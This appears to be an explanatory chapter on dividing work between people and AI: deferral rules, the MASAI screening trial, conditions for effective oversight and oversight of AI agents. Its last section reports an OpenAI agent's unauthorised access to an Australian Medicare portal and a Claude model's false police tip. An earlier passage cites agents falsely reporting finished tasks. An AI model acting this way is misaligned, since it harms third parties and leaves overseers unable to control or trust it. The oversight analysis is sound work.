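The bank still has to decide who reads which file, but it can test its decision by measuring the officer's work again a few months after the split. It can also keep her involved. A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires designers to give users an active role through meaningful tasks at every level of automation, because people cannot stay aware of a system by watching it passively.

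### Passing on the doubtful cases

A list assigns all cases of one kind to the same party. A more flexible method is deferral, a rule by which a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it.

In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed the best rule for machines that recognise patterns and can reject an input they find doubtful. The machine should pass a case on when the expected cost of its own error is higher than the cost of review. If e is the chance that the machine is wrong, C the cost of a wrong decision and R the cost of a review, it should pass the case on when

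e × C > R.

Under Chow's rule, if a mistake costs £1,000 and a review costs £50, the machine should refer a case to a person whenever its chance of error is above 5%. The rule determines who decides the case, while the action itself depends on the lending cut-off.

Chow's rule treats the cost of review as fixed, but reviewers also make mistakes, and they make more of them on some cases than on others. Methods called "learning to defer" account for this by training the rule on reviewers' past decisions as well as the machine's. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, cite work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020 as examples. If h is the reviewer's chance of error on a particular case, the machine should now pass it on only when

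e × C > h × C + R.

Suppose the machine has a 10% chance of error on both a blurred payslip and a complicated set of business accounts. Its expected cost is £100 for each, so Chow's rule would send both to the reviewer. She misreads only 3% of blurred payslips, so her expected cost for the payslip is £80, including the review. She gets 12% of complicated accounts wrong, so her expected cost for the accounts is £170. The lender should send her the payslip and leave the accounts to the machine, even though the accounts seem better suited to an expert.

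### A thousand cases

The following invented example compares four ways of dividing 1,000 cases, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard. The machine gets 1% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones wrong. A person who doesn't see the machine's answer gets 5% of the easy cases wrong, perhaps from boredom, and 12% of the hard ones. The last column again assumes that a mistake costs £1,000 and a review costs £50.

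| Who decides | Mistakes on easy cases | Mistakes on hard cases | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine decides everything | 9 | 20 | 29 | £29,000 |
| A person decides the hard cases by herself | 9 | 12 | 21 | £26,000 |
| A person reviews the machine's answers to the hard cases | 9 | 18 | 27 | £32,000 |
| A person decides everything | 45 | 12 | 57 | £107,000 |

In the third row, the reviewer shows some automation bias. She accepts 70% of the machine's 20 mistakes, which leaves 14, and wrongly overturns 5% of its 80 correct answers, which adds 4. The total is 18, two fewer than the machine makes alone. At these prices, preventing two mistakes saves £2,000, but her time costs £5,000, for a net loss of £3,000. Hiding the machine's answer from her until she has decided would turn that loss into a £3,000 gain.

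The arrangement in the fourth row produces almost twice as many mistakes as the machine alone, though many customers would think it the safest. It could be the best choice if, for example, the person got only 0.5% of the easy cases wrong and a mistake could kill someone. An organisation might then gladly pay for 1,000 reviews.

The benefit of deferral also depends on how well the machine sorts hard cases from easy ones. A model that is confident when it is wrong will sort badly. Suppose the machine passes 100 cases to the person, but only 50 of them are hard. The machine then makes 8.5 mistakes on the easy cases it keeps and 10 on the hard ones, while the person makes 2.5 on easy cases and 6 on hard ones. The total is 27, so poor sorting removes three-quarters of the benefit.

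The lender can check the sorting by having the officer decide a random sample of easy cases without seeing the machine's answers. At £50 each, 20 of these would cost £1,000. They would also give her some practice with ordinary files, which partly addresses Dekker and Woods's concern. The lender would then have decisions by both the officer and the machine on the same cases, which it needs to combine their judgments. Amin and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Peng and others that, without such joint data, no method can generally guarantee a combined prediction better than each party's own.

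### When to show the machine's answer

In learning to defer, the reviewer normally receives a case without the machine's assessment. Amin and colleagues developed a mathematical model of when the organisation should show the reviewer that assessment, withhold it, or let the machine decide alone.

They define the value of information, v, as the most that it could reduce the expected cost of a decision if someone used it perfectly. If H is what the person knows and A is the AI's output, the AI can add

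v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

People use information imperfectly, so the actual benefit of showing her the output is this amount minus the loss from her misusing it. When the loss exceeds the amount, the advice makes her decisions worse.

The added value can be far greater than the AI's value alone. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients and doctors treat it only when its probability is above 50%. A doctor notices a sign that is 12 times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, which raises the probability to 11%. The AI finds separate evidence of the same strength in old laboratory results, which alone would also raise it to 11%. Neither finding alone would justify treatment, but together they raise the probability to 59%.

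If the AI had spotted the same sign as the doctor, it would have added nothing, and she might have counted the sign twice, as the radiologists in the X-ray experiment tended to do. The best way to split the work therefore depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

| Overlap | Best arrangement as the AI improves |
|---|---|
| Low | It advises the person, and later decides alone |
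| Intermediate | The person decides without it at first, then with its advice, and later it decides alone |
| High | The person decides without it until it is good enough to decide alone |

The AI eventually decides alone in every row because the model assumes that people never get better at using the AI's advice. The model also counts only the losses from wrong decisions, so it leaves out any right to a human decision or a hearing. It is theoretical, and a lender would struggle to measure overlap exactly. Still, a manager can ask what information the reviewer has that the software lacks. An officer who has telephoned the applicant's employer has something to add to a risk score. If she only rereads the file that the software has already processed, the lender may do better to let either her or the software decide alone.

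### A tested split in breast screening

Sweden's MASAI breast-screening trial tested a different split, in which software determined how much human attention each mammogram received but did not take over any decisions. The region's radiologists normally read every mammogram twice. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the alternative in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

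The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists saw only after looking at the images without them. Radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back for more tests, though they had instructions to recall the riskiest 1% except for obvious false alarms. They could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

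The researchers intended the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers.

Because a single reader might miss more cancers, the researchers planned a safety check for when 80,000 women had joined. The detection rate with AI had to be above 3 per 1,000 women, and it was 6.1.

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
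|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

At 50 examinations an hour, a radiologist would spend about 100 hours on the lowest-scoring group for each cancer she found. A screening programme could save that time by letting the software clear these women without a radiologist, but it would miss some cancers that a radiologist would have found. MASAI did not test this approach. Someone with authority over the programme would have to decide whether radiologists could do more good by spending the time elsewhere.

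*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the full trial, which compared two groups of almost equal size. Radiologists found 338 cancers in 61,248 readings with AI support and 262 in 109,692 readings without it. The rate of false alarms was almost the same in both groups.

The main test was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, because a method that finds more cancers at screening may still miss others. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. It passed narrowly,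 but the result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening did find a larger share of all cancers in the AI group, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear.

Nobody knows yet whether the new method saves lives. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Some of the extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and a few of these might never have done so. Mostly experienced radiologists at one centre read all the images, using a single AI product. In the AI group, the software both sorted and marked the images, so the trial can't show how much each step contributed.

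Other ways of dividing the same work have also done well. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a research review, describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist with AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, within the study's margin. AI alone also met that standard. The review advises against averaging these trials because they were designed to answer different questions. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that hospitals in Denmark's capital region and some clinics in Hungary and the United States already use AI reading, and that the benefits depend on the tool and on how a clinic fits it into the work.

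### Who does what, and who can change it

Breast screening suits this approach because the cases are numerous and similar, and biopsies and later diagnoses eventually reveal most mistakes. How far the approach extends to other decisions depends partly on the stakes, whether someone can undo a mistake, the number of cases, and the explanation the organisation owes the person affected. The splits below are suggestions, and local law may require more human involvement.

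| Decision | Stakes | Can someone undo a mistake? | Volume | Reasons owed | Suggested split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a suspicious card payment | Usually low | Yes, in minutes | Very high | A short notice | The machine decides, and the customer can release the payment by confirming it |
| Refusing a personal loan | Medium to high | Partly, if the applicant complains | High | Specific reasons | The machine approves clear cases, and an officer decides doubtful ones and likely refusals |
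| Reading a screening mammogram | High | Often not, if a cancer grows | High | A clinical explanation after a recall | The machine sets the number of readers, and radiologists decide |
| Ending payment for nursing care | High | Seldom completely | Moderate | Reasons based on the patient's own condition | The machine can approve more care, but only a clinician can refuse it |

High volume favours automation only when mistakes do little harm or are easy to undo. Robodebt handled a very high volume of cases, but its mistakes were harmful and hard to undo. The need to give reasons is a separate factor, because an officer who must explain a refusal to the applicant has to look at the file anyway.

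Each split also requires people with the power to change it. An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' analysis, points out that accountability for an AI system is typically scattered across departments. An organisation should therefore assign four powers to particular posts before the system starts work.

| Decision | Sets the thresholds | Decides exceptions | Hears appeals | Can stop the system |
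|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Head of fraud prevention | Fraud analyst | Complaints officer who can pay compensation | Duty manager, at any hour |
| Personal loan | Credit committee | Loan officer | Senior officer who did not make the first decision | Head of lending or chief risk officer |
| Mammogram | Clinical board of the screening programme | Consensus meeting of two radiologists | Another radiologist, if the woman asks for a second opinion | Lead radiologist |
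| Nursing care | Insurer's medical director | Clinician in the relevant specialty | Reviewer from outside the insurer | Medical director or head of compliance |

A software supplier should not set the thresholds by default. The person who hears appeals needs to be able to accept new evidence and should report repeated errors to whoever sets the thresholds. Stopping a system should be easier than restarting it. For example, a duty manager who sees a fraud filter block every payment from one city should be able to switch it off immediately, but the head of fraud prevention should approve switching it back on.

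The power to stop a system is of little use if nobody can do the work without it. In MASAI, standard screening required 79% more readings than screening with AI. A hospital that had cut its radiologists' hours to match the lower workload would face that extra work on the day it switched the software off. It could postpone routine screening for a few weeks while it hired help. A bank cannot postpone its customers' card payments, so it should keep an older fraud filter ready to run.

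## What does a person need in order to oversee an AI system?

A person overseeing an AI system needs the authority to stop it, enough information to know when to do so, and managers who will support the decision. A bank's duty manager may have the power to switch off a fraud filter but no way of knowing that it has started to block honest customers. Or she may notice the problem but leave the filter running because her director complained about lost business the last time she stopped it. In both cases a person is formally in charge, but the filter keeps blocking honest customers.

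Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person is effective at it if and only if she has four things:

- causal power, meaning that her actions can really change the system or its effects, which rules out a broken stop button or an objection that everyone ignores;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the system, the risk and the possible remedies to choose well;
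- self-control, meaning that she can decide on an action and carry it out, which is difficult if she is exhausted or the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk, unlike a racist who oversees university admissions in order to overrule good scores for applicants of colour.

The first three are also conditions for moral responsibility according to Sterz et al., so a clerk who lacks any of them cannot fairly be blamed for a mistake. People seem to sense this. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and were less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

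The definition is hard to dispute, since someone who can see a risk, can stop it and wants to stop it usually will. The main difficulty is deciding how much knowledge or power is enough. Sterz and her co-authors deliberately leave that to be decided in each context.

### Several overseers

One person rarely has all the knowledge needed to oversee an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by 20 researchers from several disciplines, divides oversight into at least three layers. One person watches individual outputs, another watches how the system behaves over time, and a third checks that it meets legal and contractual duties.

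One of the researchers' examples is software that scores recorded job interviews. It transcribes speech badly when the sound is poor, and worse still if the applicant's first language is not English. A hiring manager can see a warning about one applicant's transcript and ignore the score, but she is unlikely to notice that a whole group of applicants is scoring lower than it did last month. A technician with figures for each group can notice this, and a compliance officer can judge whether it is unfair and stop the software. When they wrote down who did what, the researchers found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

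Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three things an organisation might want from an overseer. She might take over when the system fails, as Uber expected of its safety driver. She might catch the system's errors, as the lender expects of its clerk. Or she and the system might do better together than either could alone. This third aim is the most demanding, and experiments suggest that people often fail to achieve it. An organisation needs to specify which of these it wants before it can judge whether its oversight is working.

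### Turning the conditions into checks

An employer can check most of what a reviewer needs without reading her mind.

| What she needs | How to check | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Time some careful reviews | Her quota allows less time than they took |
| Authority to refuse | Find refusals that took effect without a manager's approval | There are none, or managers usually reverse them |
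| Information beyond the score | List what she can see that the model did not use | Her screen only repeats the model's inputs |
| Training | Give her cases of a kind the system is known to get wrong | She can explain the software but misses its errors |
| Protection from pressure to agree | Compare what agreeing and disagreeing cost her | Only disagreement requires a report |

If a loan file takes six minutes to review carefully, a clerk assigned 400 files a day has time for only 80 in an eight-hour day. The lender could fix this by hiring four more clerks or giving her fewer files, but not by reminding her to be careful.

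Of the 16 factors Sterz and colleagues list, only training can help with all four conditions. They cite research in which people became better at spotting a system's errors after practising on them. But training has limits. The doctors who were misled by faulty suggestions had already taken a 20-hour course.

Pressure is easy to overlook because it may come from a sensible rule. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after overruling a system may stop overruling it, even when they think it is wrong. If approving a recommendation takes one minute and rejecting it takes ten because of the form, each rejection puts the clerk nine decisions behind on her daily target. The lender could also ask for a short reason for a random sample of approvals, and leave time spent on rejections out of the target.

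Requiring the clerk to reject a set number of recommendations would be a poor remedy, because the clerk could meet the quota by rejecting good ones. Sterz and her co-authors say that people in badly designed jobs may overrule a system just to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, accepts that designers cannot stop an overseer with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

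Conflicting duties can also distort a reviewer's intentions. An HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfair scores may have to invite people who look worse on paper to fulfil the second duty. Giving that duty to somebody else would remove the conflict, but the employer would have to pay another salary.

### Testing the reviewers

A reviewer who passes all these checks is able to catch mistakes but may not do so in practice. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who hears of a "human in the loop" to ask what effect the person has and whether there is evidence for it. An organisation can collect that evidence in several ways. However, Gaube and colleagues caution that standard evaluation methods may be too simple for the combination of people, software and workplace rules.

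The most direct way to test whether a reviewer catches an AI system's errors is to place known errors among real cases. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices. A lender could add invented loan files, as long as someone removes them before any money is paid out. If a loan clerk catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, too wide a range to tell a good reviewer from a poor one. If she catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 78%.

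A clerk who rejected every file would catch every planted error, so the lender must also count how often she rejects files known to be sound. The test still covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. It may also overstate how well she normally performs, because the planted errors keep her alert. If one real file in 500 contains an error, she sees fewer than one error a day, and planting four a day makes errors about six times as common.

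A colleague can reveal errors that nobody planted by deciding a random sample of files without seeing the score or the clerk's decision. Suppose the two disagree on 24 of 200 files, and a panel finds that the colleague was right about 18 of them. If the clerk followed the software in all 18, the score is probably leading her to repeat the software's mistakes. At six minutes a file, the sample would take the colleague 20 hours. It would still miss any error that both of them make, for example because a plumber's new contract is missing from the file.

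Override rates mean little by themselves, as the radiologists who came to reject fewer of an AI's flags showed, but the lender can also check whether the loans were repaid. Suppose the clerk approves 60 loans that the software would have refused. The software estimated their average risk of default at 15%, so about nine of the borrowers should default if it was right. If only five do, that counts in the clerk's favour, but there would be about a one in ten chance of five or fewer defaults even if the software's estimate was right. The comparison also leaves out the people she refused against the software's advice, because they never had a loan to repay.

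The lender cannot use any of these tests to explain a particular decision to the person it affected. It needs a record of the applicant's data, the version of the model, the score and cut-off, what the clerk saw, what she decided and why. It can test its records by choosing ten decisions from six months ago and asking an employee who was not involved to reconstruct them. But a log can show only that the clerk had a payslip open for 40 seconds, not that she read it, and she may have copied her reason from the previous file.

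### Why approving every action fails with AI agents

All of these tests require a case to review. An AI agent may instead produce a stream of small actions, none of which looks like a decision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research-group leader's email and handles dozens of messages an hour. If the agent takes 40 actions an hour and she spends a minute checking each one, she spends 40 minutes of every hour checking and might as well answer the messages herself. If she spends three seconds on each, she is approving actions without properly checking them.

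A person who carefully approves each action can still miss harm that builds up gradually. In the same example, the agent declines each meeting for a sensible reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, its refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group leader might well have approved every refusal, even though she would object to the pattern.

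An agent's actions also depend on its earlier ones. Suppose a bank's agent records a customer's new address wrongly, sends a payment reminder there, adds a late fee when no money arrives, and then proposes to report the missed payment to a credit agency. An officer who is asked to approve only the report sees what looks like a customer who ignored a reminder. Errors are more likely in longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without an error only 82% of the time.

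### Limits set in advance

An alternative is to set limits before the agent starts. A bank might let an agent waive late fees of up to £25 without asking anyone. This protects against a single large mistake, but 3,000 waivers of £25 would cost the bank £75,000 without breaking the limit. The agent might also give nearly all the waivers to customers who complain in the bank's app, while customers who complain by letter keep paying.

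Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory" oversight, which builds on such limits. Before the agent starts, the person responsible for it sets out its purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should respect, and when it must stop and ask. She then regularly checks what it did for patterns she would not have endorsed, and revises the instructions.

| | Step-by-step approval | Fixed limits | Anticipatory oversight |
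|---|---|---|---|
| When a person acts | Before every action | Before the agent starts | Before it starts, when it asks for help, and after each period of work |
| Fee waivers | An officer approves each one | Up to £25 per customer | The same limit, plus the aim of helping people in hardship, referral of bereaved customers, and a weekly review of who benefited |
| Main weakness | She stops reading | The agent does harm within the limits | Nobody studies the results or revises the instructions |

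A person overseeing an AI agent must be able to express her reasons, not just a list of rules, in a form the agent can follow. She needs records she can read, since a million machine-readable justifications would be useless to her. Her changes must reach the agent before it repeats the problem. She cannot rely only on the agent's own account, because a study that Baum and colleagues cite found agents reporting that they had completed tasks when they had not.

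If harm occurs anyway, the person who set the instructions owes an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. This extends Kiener's view of the lorry driver. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened, for example because she wrote careless instructions or never read the records. If the agent ignored sound instructions, its provider must answer for that. Both may owe the injured person a full explanation.

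Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could produce impressive documents without real control. They also restrict their account to one person supervising one or more agents, and say that it needs further work before it covers several people sharing the job, or an institution. This is a serious limitation for regulated work. At a bank, for example, the compliance department might write the limits, an operations team might read the records and a senior manager might answer to the regulator. The proposal is also philosophical, and no trial has shown that it prevents harm. Baum and colleagues conclude from their own standard that an organisation should wait if effective oversight of a high-risk agent is not yet possible. They think the evidence on current agents suggests that such oversight is not yet possible.

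### Does the AI Act fit agents?

The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, a category that may exclude many agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the duties fit agents poorly even where they apply. Article 14 assumes that a person can follow what the system is doing and halt it in a safe state. But an automatic shutdown works only if somebody has foreseen which events should trigger it, and undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to. A bank that can restore a deleted note may still be unable to recover a payment that has left the country.

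They also find a gap between the provider's duties and the deployer's. The provider must design for oversight, but in their reading, the deployer's duty to follow the instructions for use does not clearly require it to carry out complex oversight measures. The provider may also lack information from the company that made the underlying model.

Baum and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14, and that writing an agent's instructions and inspecting its work could fall under the deployer's duty to use the system properly. Both readings depend heavily on what the provider's instructions require. If the instructions require a bank to review its agent's fee waivers every week, a bank that never does so will struggle to claim it followed them. If they require only that a human supervise the agent, Gardhouse and colleagues' objection is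 much stronger.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Organisations that follow it first assess the risks and limit what an agent can access and do. They also decide which actions, such as irreversible ones, need a person's approval, and check that these approvals remain effective.

This combines limits with selective approval, which is more practical than approving everything. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 20 of them reach a checkpoint, an officer can review each one for ten minutes and finish in under three and a half hours. The approach depends on choosing the right 20, much as deferral depends on sorting hard cases from easy ones. A checkpoint for large payments, for example, would not have caught the wrongly recorded address.

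### Who answered for two agents, and how late

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

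| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff found the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The news reached the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | 92 |
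| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach | 97 |

OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend, but the company had to answer for them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Albanese by telephone, and its staff briefed officials. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government, and that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. He dated the breach to 18 July, a month later than the tabled documents did. Ministers in turn had to answer to parliament, which received the documents in November after a senator asked for them.

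The delay had several causes. OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so faster inspection might have shortened the first 54 days. Another 29 days passed after the company had documented what happened. The government then took nine days to pass the message from a public inbox to the people who needed it.

Anthropic's case involved a smaller action but a similar delay. In July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic reported it about two months later, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If detectives had believed the tip, they might have questioned an innocent person before anyone at Anthropic knew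 its model had written it.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would shorten only the delay between discovery and reporting. A company that lets agents act on other people's systems also has to decide how soon someone will check what the agents did and whom that person should call.
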